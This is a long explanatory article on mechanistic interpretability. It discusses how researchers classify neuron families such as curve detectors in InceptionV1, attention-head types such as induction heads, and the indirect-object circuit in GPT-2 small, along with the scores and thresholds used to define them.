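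The sorting worked least well in the fifth layer, mixed3b, which has 480 neurons. Many of them could not be described simply in terms of lines, textures or colours, but were not yet specific to an object either. Some seemed to be a step towards detecting certain animal body parts but also responded to many other things. The team left these outside the neat families. In the next layer, they found a neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with odd secondary responses at two other angles. In photographs, it fired for the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They decided that it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and acknowledged that such decisions are partly subjective.

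Network Dissection, an automatic alternative to these subjective judgements, compares where a neuron fires with image regions that people have labelled, and gives the neuron the label that fits best. In mixed3b, many neurons looked like ordinary curve, boundary or eye detectors, but the method matched them with other concepts, often whole objects that such an early layer probably can't detect. For neuron 372 the best match was "cat", but the neuron seems to detect whiskers pointing left. The method can only assign labels from its existing set, and whiskers usually appear on cats. However, the team's own label for neuron 372 also rests largely on looking at examples.

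### What "detects curves" means

The team tested the curve detectors of mixed3b much more thoroughly than any other family. These ten neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues excluded from this family neurons for lines and sharp corners, and neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or a spiral.

By calling them curve detectors, the team meant four things. The neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany curves. They respond to many kinds of curve, regardless of colour, brightness or texture. They have no meaningful second function. Finally, the ten together cover every orientation. *Zoom In* offers seven kinds of evidence:

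| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images optimised to excite the neurons turn into curves |
| Photographs | The strongest responses are to curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones to flatter or tilted curves |
| Drawn stimuli | Some drawn curves raise activation to 24 standard deviations above average, while lines and corners have a much weaker effect |
| Rotation | As a photograph turns, one neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts |
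| Construction | The weights from earlier curve detectors form the shape of a curve |
| Use | Later neurons for circles, spirals and 3D curvature take input from the curve detectors |
| Reimplementation | Neurons with weights set by hand behave much like the originals |

The last test is unusual because it requires the researchers to know how the detector works, not just when it fires. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-built neurons approximated the natural ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. But they were less robust to colour and texture, so the hand-set weights leave out part of what the network learned.

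Showing that the neurons have no second function is harder. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. He compared his labels with the activations of neuron 379. When it fired strongly, the image almost always contained a suitable curve. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When activations are weighted by size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total.

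The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires. After labelling hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and no longer trusted himself to spot faint curves. When the team visualised which earlier neurons had excited neuron 379, they found subtle curves in many of the images he had labelled as unrelated. The check is reasonable, but it uses the detector's own inputs to correct the labels meant to test it.

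Sensitivity is a bigger problem. The neuron fired weakly or not at all on most of the images that Cammarata labelled as curves, partly because such activations are much more common than strong ones. The team thought that labelling errors would dominate any estimate of sensitivity and didn't publish one. Their claim is therefore mainly about specificity at high activations. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Olah and colleagues do not rule out a rare second stimulus that also activates the neuron.

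The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the orientations they cover. The team thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, helped to fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layers and found latents that filled several gaps. A double curve neuron split mainly into three latents, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. With a heavier sparsity penalty, this third latent became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the neuron was a product of superposition and not a separate kind of feature.

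Gorton also trained an SAE on the second layer, where the 2020 team had been unable to classify neuron 44. The SAE split this neuron into latents for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. These are selected examples and not a survey of the layers, but they indicate that some of the unclassified neurons were mixtures of features from recognisable families. The curve latents may form a continuous range of orientations, in which case there would be no definite number of curve detectors.

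### Motifs: grouping circuits by their pattern

Families group features by what they respond to. Olah and colleagues group circuits by motif, a term they borrowed from systems biology for a pattern of connections that recurs in networks of genes or neurons. Understanding a motif makes it easier for biologists to understand every network that contains it.

One motif is union over cases. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which run in parallel over three layers. Later neurons respond to both pathways, so they detect a dog's head whichever way it faces. A cruder method would be to detect eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Complex Gabor neurons are a simpler example of the motif, since they respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark.

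The two dog pathways also inhibit each other. In his rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah compares this to the toggle switch, a motif in gene networks in which two genes each suppress the other and promote themselves, so the cell ends up with one of them active. InceptionV1 has no loops, but its successive layers can act like successive time steps. Suppose the evidence is 3 for a left-facing head and 2 for a right-facing one, and each pathway subtracts half of the other's value at every layer. In the next layer, left is $3 - 1 = 2$ and right is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. In the layer after that, left is 1.75, and right falls below zero, so ReLU sets it to zero.

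The most common motif in the early layers is equivariance. Formally, a function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $g$ if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x).$$

For the curve detectors, $x$ is an image and $f(x)$ is the list of ten activations at some point in it. If the detectors' orientations were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and rotating the image by 36 degrees would move every activation one place along the list. For example, if detector 3 had an activation of 5 and the others 0, then after the rotation detector 4 would have an activation of 5 and the others 0.

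The connections between families follow the same pattern. If $T$ turns each feature into its rotated version, then approximately

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)},$$

where $W_{a \to b}$ is the set of weights from feature $a$ to feature $b$. A researcher who understands the weights into one curve detector can rotate them to get the weights into the rest. Olah's note estimates that equivariance can simplify circuits in early vision by as much as a factor of 50.

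*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes similar variation in scale, hue and left-right reflection. To test whether families like the curve detectors are rotated copies of one feature, the team trained a new classifier in which they forced half of the neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies. If the idea was right, this network should learn such families too. It learned curve, boundary, divot and fur detectors much like those in mixed3b, although its accuracy was very poor because the team hadn't tuned it. This successful prediction is better evidence than another example from InceptionV1 would be, because the team had formed the hypothesis by studying InceptionV1.

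But the equation only holds approximately. Some families are missing a member, and a neuron may have a small exception that its rotated counterparts lack. The paper also uses "equivariance" for pairs such as long-snouted and short-snouted dog detectors, where no simple operation on an image turns one case into the other. It acknowledges that this is not equivariance in the classical sense.

A circuit can also exhibit several motifs at once. The dog-head circuit is a union over cases, a toggle switch and an example of reflection equivariance. This overlap doesn't matter if motifs are tools for understanding circuits, but a count of circuits by motif would include this one three times. Many of the statistical methods biologists use to study motifs assume that most pairs of nodes are unconnected. Neural networks usually have some weight between every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, so researchers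 have mostly recognised motifs by eye.

### Recurrence in other image classifiers

Olah and colleagues described their first evidence that features recur across models as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in classifiers with quite different designs, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Some low-level features also appeared in models trained to recognise places instead of objects. They planned a third article on curve detectors that would compare them across models, but the project's index in the online journal Distill lists only the first two.

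The evidence for high-low frequency detectors is more detailed. Schubert and colleagues found them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In each network the detectors together covered all orientations. The researchers also found that AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 all build them by combining a fine-texture component with a coarse-texture component. Two neuroscientists studying a different question, Entezari and Bair (2019), had already reported AlexNet units that respond to boundaries between blurred and sharp areas, and predicted that the visual cortex might contain them too. These units seem to be much the same as high-low frequency detectors.

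However, the family may not stay the same as models grow. Olah's note reports that some of the largest vision models had more specialised detectors. One of them, which Olah thought was InceptionV3, had separate neurons for transitions from high to medium frequency and from medium to low. Others had various texture contrast detectors. A periodic table would have to classify these as new families or as subdivisions of the old one. The same question arises when latents split in larger SAEs.

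Birds are grouped by common descent, but separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so descent can't explain why their features are alike. Olah compares the recurrence of features to convergent evolution, in which similar pressures produce similar results, as when bats and dolphins independently evolved echolocation. He notes that echolocation is a capability, whereas a family of neurons is part of a network's internal mechanism. Two species that independently evolve the same chemical would be a closer comparison. He also warns readers to take all his biological analogies "with a big grain of salt".

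### Sorting neurons by a score

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a numerical rule to look for recurring neurons. They took five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which had the same design and training data but started from different random parameters. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and compared every neuron in the first model with every neuron in each of the other four. The score for neuron $i$, its excess correlation, is

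$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{i,j} - \max_j \bar{\rho}^{\,m}_{i,j}\Big).$$

Here $\rho^{m}_{i,j}$ is the correlation between the activations of neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ in model $m$. The baseline, $\bar{\rho}^{\,m}_{i,j}$, is the same correlation after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of model $m$. Subtracting the baseline removes similarity that would appear even if individual neurons had no special importance.

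A neuron counts as universal if its score exceeds 0.5. For example, if its best matches in the other models have an average correlation of 0.75 and the baseline is 0.2, it scores 0.55 and qualifies. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled threshold. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in the small GPT-2.

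The rule identifies universal neurons without anyone having to interpret them. The researchers then inspected these neurons by hand and sorted them into families, much as the OpenAI team had done. Some respond to a particular letter and to words beginning with it, some to a token's position in the text, and one to medical writing. Most had a clear interpretation, and their activations were usually negative with occasional large positive values, as one would expect of neurons that each detect a single rare feature. The score helped the researchers choose which neurons to study, but sorting them into families still depended on human judgement.

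*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) repeated the comparison at several points in the training of five GPT-2 models. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% remained universal at later stages. Ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse, a causal effect that correlation alone could not have shown.

The score measures whether individual neurons recur, and a family can recur when its members don't. This may help explain why the share was only between 1% and 5%, which looks low beside the reports from image classifiers, especially since the five models differed only in their starting parameters. Suppose one classifier has curve detectors at 0, 36 and 72 degrees and so on, and another has them at 18, 54 and 90. Both have the whole family, but each detector's closest match would respond to somewhat different curves, and the correlation might fall below the threshold. Superposition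 could also hide shared features by spreading them over different neurons in each model. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) suggests that superposition is why structure such as neuron families is hard to find in language models, but mentions neurons for a particular token in a particular language as a likely family.

### Are the boundaries arbitrary?

The 2020 team had asked whether their families reflected real clusters or were just a convenient arrangement. InceptionV1's design offers a partial check. Most of its layers consist of four parallel branches, and neurons in one branch have no access to the others until the branches rejoin. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, report that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be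 roughly

$$\left(\frac{96}{480}\right)^{30} = 0.2^{30} \approx 10^{-21}.$$

Similarly, all nine detectors in mixed3a that contrast colour with black and white are in a branch with 32 of its 256 neurons.

The calculation assumes that the researchers chose the group before they looked at the branches. The branch also applies its weights to larger patches of the image than the other branches do, which might suit curves. Voss and colleagues reply that the equivalent branch in mixed3a has the same patch size but specialises in colour. Even so, the result supports only a broad group of curve-related features, including plain curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes, and does not show where to draw the lines between those families.

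The specialisation is also less clear-cut for latents than for neurons. When Gorton trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, the latents concentrated in that branch were disproportionately curve detectors, but even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and many others were spread over several branches. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found examples of specialisation in the next five layers too.

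A more direct test is to let an algorithm do the sorting. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a variant of the SAE on mixed3b that learns how each latent's direction changes when the image turns or flips. The training data included 32 versions of every image, in sixteen orientations with and without a mirror reflection. To compare two latents, Gorton transformed one of them in all 32 ways and kept the highest similarity:

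$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\, \cos\big(d_i,\, g(d_j)\big),$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the latents' learned directions across all 32 versions. Two curve detectors at different angles can therefore score close to 1.

On a map based on these scores, the latents formed clusters that largely matched the families from 2020. A map of ordinary SAE latents, based on plain cosine similarity, had much fuzzier boundaries between families. The match with the 2020 families is good evidence that the original sorting was not arbitrary, but the new score treats rotated and reflected copies as the same, as the 2020 team did. Someone more interested in orientation than in shape could choose a different score and get different groups. One cluster also contained both divots and corners, in a continuous range from angular to curved, so a researcher who wanted two families would have to decide where to divide it.

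## Induction heads: a category defined by a score

Researchers sort attention heads into types, as they sort neurons into families. The best-known type is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reads "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". A group at Anthropic first described these heads in 2021. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues gave the type a measurable definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and argued that it might account for most of what language models learn from their prompts.

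### How an induction head works

Suppose token B comes right after token A in a text, and A appears again later (A B ... A). The model has to predict the token after the second A. The induction mechanism requires two heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at B then records both that this token is B and that the token before it was A.
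2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches keys that record a preceding A. The key at B does, so the head puts most of its attention on B.
3. The induction head copies B into the stream at the second A. This raises B's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability for the next token.

The rule applies to any A and B, even a pair that never occurred together in training, but it can lead to wrong predictions. As induction heads formed, the models that Olsson and colleagues studied got better at predicting the recurring name "Dursleys" in the opening of Harry Potter, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

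A single head could not do this, because it compares the current token with each earlier token, and B by itself does not resemble A. Induction heads therefore don't form in ordinary one-layer models.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research checked the account in two-layer models by replacing the heads' attention with idealised patterns. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact A B ... A matches recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches, as in A B C ... A B, recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

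Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one to find B. The term "induction head" may therefore cover two mechanisms that produce similar behavior, much as "jade" covers two similar minerals.

### The two scores

In 2021 the Anthropic group used the name "induction heads" for heads that showed what they later called "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together", which amounts to defining them by typical examples rather than exactly. They could read the mechanism from the weights in small models without MLP layers, but this was much harder in large models, so their 2022 paper defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. On that sequence, an induction head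 must show both prefix matching, which means attending to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and copying, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens are random because, in ordinary text, a head could attend to the right word for many other reasons. For example, it might attend to "Dursley" after "Mrs" because surnames often follow titles.

To score prefix matching, researchers average the attention that a head gives to the correct tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$, and add up

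$$\sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1}),$$

where $a(x \to y)$ is the head's attention weight on $y$ when the model reads $x$. They then rescale the sum to lie between 0 and 1 and average it over 1,000 sequences.

For example, the input might be three tokens repeated once, "fig owl tin fig owl tin". At the second "fig", the correct target is the first "owl", and the head might give it a weight of 0.9. At the second "owl", the target is the first "tin", with a weight of perhaps 0.8. At the second "tin", the target is the second "fig", because it came straight after the first "tin", and its weight might be 0.4. The score is the average of these weights, 0.7. Olsson and colleagues calculated the score in much the same way, using 25 random tokens repeated four times.

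For the copying score, they added up the head's direct increases to all tokens' logits, ignoring decreases, and calculated the attended token's share of the total. They rescaled this share to run from −1, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's logit.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" sets no threshold for either the prefix matching score or the copying score. It reports that in practice the scores form a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance. Requiring both properties excludes some heads, such as a few in models with more than 16 layers that scored well on prefix matching but below zero on copying.

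*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses prefix matching alone to identify induction heads. It cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first, and found that the model's total copying capacity fell almost steadily, starting with the first head removed. If nearly every head copies a little, the copying score does not separate induction heads from the rest. But using prefix matching alone means that heads that match prefixes and have negative copying scores also count as induction heads.

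### From literal copying to looser patterns

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain more than literal repetition. They proposed that in large models the same heads also complete patterns of the form A\* B\* ... A → B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. Their examples came from a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
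| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Given the same sentence in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next. The researchers tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

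All three heads also copy random sequences, so Olsson and colleagues count them as induction heads. The translation head has a low copying score, though, and a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude it. The researchers suspected that later layers must process its output before it has its full effect.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes its examples of induction heads completing looser patterns, such as translation, as anecdotal. It acknowledges that this ability could not yet be proved in general from the mechanism. The random-token test doesn't measure the ability, so a head that translates well but never copies literally would fail, and a head that only copies would pass.

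### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of its prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the loss, or prediction error, on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, measured in natural logarithms. At a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period, in models of many sizes.

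To test whether the two were connected, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the model learns, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. When this value is small, the key at B is mostly the key of A, so induction no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models hardly develop, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

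The strongest evidence came from ablation, which showed that induction heads were responsible for almost all the in-context learning in small models without MLP layers. The researchers had no ablations for their large models. Their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models was correlational, and they rated it as medium.

The gap in the definition weakens the claim further. Literal copying helps a model predict recurring names and phrases, which improves its result on the loss measure. But it doesn't explain how a model learns a new task from a few examples, as with the numbered lines above. That part of the claim depends on looser pattern completion, and the evidence for that was a handful of selected heads. Ablation can't show which behavior is responsible, since it removes everything a head does, including anything the definition leaves out.

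Yin and Steinhardt tested the claim in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model ten examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, with the answers shuffled. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If this raised the probability of the right answer from 10% to 16%, the head would score 0.06.

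"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" compares the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But heads in one group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score, so ablating induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

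When the researchers ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well on new tasks as they did with random heads ablated. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still seriously hurt performance. On the loss measure from 2022, induction heads mattered more in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. So the original claim holds up better for the loss measure than for learning from examples, which is what most researchers now mean by in-context learning.

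Other evidence suggests that the appearance of induction heads is still an important point in training. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced every head's behaviour with its average over a large body of text. In three Pythia models, this left the loss unchanged early in training but started to raise it around the time induction began. They also ranked heads by how far they depart from their average. Heads already known for in-context learning ranked near the top, but so did heads that track position or content. The ranking doesn't require a test of copying, but it doesn't separate induction from other uses of context.

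### Where to put the threshold

Anyone who wants to count induction heads has to turn a continuous score into a yes or no. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, divides a head's attention to the target by the attention that each token would get if the head spread it evenly:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of targets. A head whose highest selectivity is at least 30 joins that class, which might be induction, previous-token or one of four others. To count as part of the induction circuit, it needs an induction selectivity of at least 50. With 256 tokens and one target, the even share is about 0.4%, so the two thresholds correspond to about 12% and 20% of the head's attention. A head that gives the target 15% could be an induction head but wouldn't be in the induction circuit.

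Xu may not have used exactly this formula. With 256 tokens its maximum is 255, but the paper reports selectivities above a million for some previous-token heads. That would be possible if the calculation divided by the attention the head actually gives to other tokens.

Xu chose the threshold of 50 because ablating every head above it reduced one model's accuracy on an induction test to zero. In Pythia 1B, three of the 128 heads pass this threshold, and they account for 94% of the total effect of ablation. Six heads would pass at a threshold of 30, and eleven at 10. In another model of similar size, two heads with a selectivity of at least 100 accounted for nearly the whole effect. These effects are small in absolute terms, because the models gave the right answer at most 5% of the time even before ablation.

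The test may be part of the reason. In Xu's sequences, A and B appear once among random filler, and then A appears again, so only one token matches. When a whole sequence repeats, as in the 2022 test, the tokens before A match too. A head that needs two matching tokens could pass the 2022 test and fail Xu's.

Some researchers choose a fixed share of heads instead. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) takes the top 2% of heads in each layer by a copy score, so every layer contributes heads even if none of its heads copies much. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% across the whole model, which would be about three of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Balogh's *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) counts 16 induction heads in the same model using a repeated-sequence test.

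### Bloom filter heads

Balogh was mainly looking for a different type of head, one that detects whether the current token has appeared before without retrieving what came next. Such a head would resemble a Bloom filter, a data structure that checks whether an item is in a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item that is there, but it sometimes gives a false alarm for one that isn't, and does so more often as the set grows.

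To qualify as an induction head, a head had to give a repeated word more than three times the baseline attention and miss fewer than 10% of repeats. Four heads met both criteria, with 51 to 146 times the baseline attention. The next-best head reached 2.7 times the baseline, so almost any threshold between 2.7 and 51 would have selected the same four.

One of them, head 0 in layer 3, turned out not to belong. In the first experiment, longer texts also contained more distinct tokens, so either could have caused the rise in false alarms. Balogh then fixed the length at 200 tokens and varied only the number of distinct ones. Like ordinary heads, head 0 now gave a false alarm for every new token, even when the text had only five distinct tokens, because it was attending to everything earlier in the text.

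This left three Bloom filter heads, 11 previous-token heads and 16 induction heads. The groups don't overlap, and the other 114 heads belong to none of them. Two of the three Bloom filter heads rarely gave false alarms, but their error rates don't follow the formula for a Bloom filter. The third does follow it, but its capacity is so small that it gave a false alarm every time with 50 distinct tokens, like the head that Balogh had rejected. "Bloom filter head" is therefore a loose name for a group of heads that may not share a mechanism.

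### Sorting without a threshold, and heads for retrieval

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) classifies heads without thresholds, by which position most often makes the largest contribution to a head's output. If it is the current token, the head is a Retriever. If it is the attention sink, a token (usually the first) that absorbs attention when no other token is useful to the head, the head is a Mixer. The remaining heads, in which no particular source dominates, are Reset heads.

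Retrievers made up between 5.8% and 17.2% of heads. Mixers were the largest group in some models and Reset heads in others, but the proportions in each model changed by less than five percentage points between two collections of text. Stable proportions don't make the classes natural, because a head that barely favours one source gets the same label as a head that uses it every time.

A Retriever is different from a retrieval head, which Wu and colleagues defined in 2024. Their test hides a sentence, the "needle", in a long text and asks a question about it. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* that a head scores a point whenever the model outputs a word of the needle while the head attends most strongly to that word. The score is the number of points divided by the length of the needle, and the threshold for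 a retrieval head is only 0.01.

An induction head could easily pass the retrieval test. Suppose the needle is about San Francisco and the model has just written "San". The token that followed "San" in the needle is "Francisco", which is both the induction target and the word to retrieve. The two tests can therefore select the same heads, even though they use different situations.

At this low threshold, Patel and colleagues found that between 18% and 26% of the heads in three models were retrieval heads in at least one of five languages. They also defined retrieval-transition heads, which attend to a needle in one language while the model writes its equivalent in another. In Qwen2.5-7B with English output, only two heads ranked in the top 15 on both scores, but 63 ranked in the top 100 on both. Whether the two kinds of head are separate types depends on how many top-ranked heads are compared.

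In their 2022 work on looser patterns, Olsson and colleagues found a head that both copied and translated. In these models, however, the heads that contribute most to retrieving words verbatim mostly differ from those that contribute most to retrieving them across languages.

### Induction in ordinary prose

Tests with random tokens and hidden sentences show what heads can do, but not how often they do it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B put their attention while the model processed passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to attention sinks. Of the rest, about half went to the current token or the 64 tokens before it. The classic induction target, the token after the last occurrence of the current one, received only 1.7%.

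Longer matches attracted more attention. A token received 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance after a one-token match, 3.8 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. This agrees with Scherlis's finding that two-token matches improved the account of an induction head.

Induction may still be important despite its small share of attention. The 1.7% is an average over all heads and positions, and in one head in layer 18, tokens that follow a match received about half of the attention that didn't go to sinks. Oskin ablated no heads, so the figures show where attention goes but not how much the model depends on that attention.

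The study also gives some support to the looser kind of induction. A set of 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current word helped to predict the model's next token. In about a tenth of the predictions Oskin made with these heads, the heads were right and a rule that picks the longest literal match was wrong. In these cases, the earlier passage they used usually shared no preceding words with the current one. After "to pay the", for example, they used "to tell the coach" from the same scene. Literal matching doesn't explain such choices, and it is unclear what does.

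### Exclusive classes or roles

The same census is also evidence against giving each head one label. Oskin divided attention into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or an induction target, and found only one head that was nearly pure. In the median head, the most common operation received just 23% of the attention that didn't go to sinks. Purity depends on how broad the categories are. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure readers of nearby text.

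Assigning each head only to its highest-scoring class can hide a second function. In some models, at least 70% of heads favour the first token, a common attention sink. A head that performs induction when a pattern repeats, but otherwise attends to the first token, may be classed only as a first-token head. Xu therefore also lists every head above the induction threshold, whichever class it scores highest in. The extra induction heads this identifies in Pythia 1B probably have both roles.

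Balogh's three groups don't overlap, but a head with a very distinctive response to repetition may also contribute to other computations. Ablating the Bloom filter heads, for example, affected the model's processing of new tokens as well as repeated ones.

Heads can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in Pythia models had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They never saw the reverse. A more useful mechanism may replace induction in these heads, or the heads may perform both, with lower induction scores because their attention is now split between the two. Yin and Steinhardt doubt that function-vector heads depend on induction in general, since removing those with low induction scores still hurts performance, but the heads that changed could still perform both functions.

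It is therefore safer to treat "induction head" as the name of a role, which a head may have on some inputs and at some stages of training. Researchers name heads in the indirect-object circuit in a similar way, for what they do in that one task. A single label per head is reasonable when the scores have a wide gap, like the one between 51 and 2.7 for repeated words. Without such a gap, a count such as "16 induction heads" means little unless the researchers also report the test and the threshold.

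## The indirect-object circuit: what makes a set of components a circuit

To describe a circuit, researchers have to decide which components to include and what to call each one. They have examined both choices most closely for the indirect-object circuit, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced in GPT-2 small.

The task is to supply the next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and similar sentences. The right answer is the indirect object, Mary, and the most plausible wrong answer is the subject, John. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from templates, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

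### Seven classes of head

One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes:

1. Two previous-token heads act at "went", the token after the first "John", and record there that the token before it was "John".
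2. Three duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
3. Four induction heads also act at the second "John", but attend to "went", where the previous-token heads have left their record. They too signal where the first "John" was.
4. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up these signals and use them to steer the name movers away from John.
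5. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name, Mary, and raise its logit.
6. Two negative name-mover heads attend to names in the same way but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.
7. Eight backup name-mover heads take over when the ordinary name movers stop working.

The researchers worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They paired each sentence with a copy containing three unrelated names, so nothing in the copy indicated which name should come next. They then gave one head the output it would have had on the copy, but let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's query. A sharp fall in the logit difference meant that the route from the head to that destination mattered.

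Wang and colleagues also tested what the heads do. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the correct name. When they passed the residual stream at a name directly through a name mover's value and output matrices, the same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the name itself. By altering the signals separately, the researchers found that

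$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t.$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to Mary's position. The value of $t$ is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it carries an unrelated name and −1 if it carries "Mary". With the wrong position and the right name, the formula gives −1.32, so the model should prefer "John". The model did prefer "John", with a measured difference of −0.99.

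The backup name movers are a less uniform class, grouped by the size of their effect rather than by shared behaviour. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues kept the eight otherwise unclassified heads whose effect then exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble name movers, but two attend equally to both names and two favour the subject.

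### Two of the four induction heads

Wang and colleagues named the heads mainly for what they do in this task. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, wanted labelled heads to test a new way of comparing heads by their weights. They calculated new scores for GPT-2 small's heads on repeated sequences of 100 random tokens. These heads scored highest for induction (9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero):

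| Head | Induction score | Class in the indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.936 | None |
| 5.5 | 0.927 | Induction |
| 6.9 | 0.925 | Induction |
| 7.10 | 0.914 | None |
| 7.2 | 0.849 | None |
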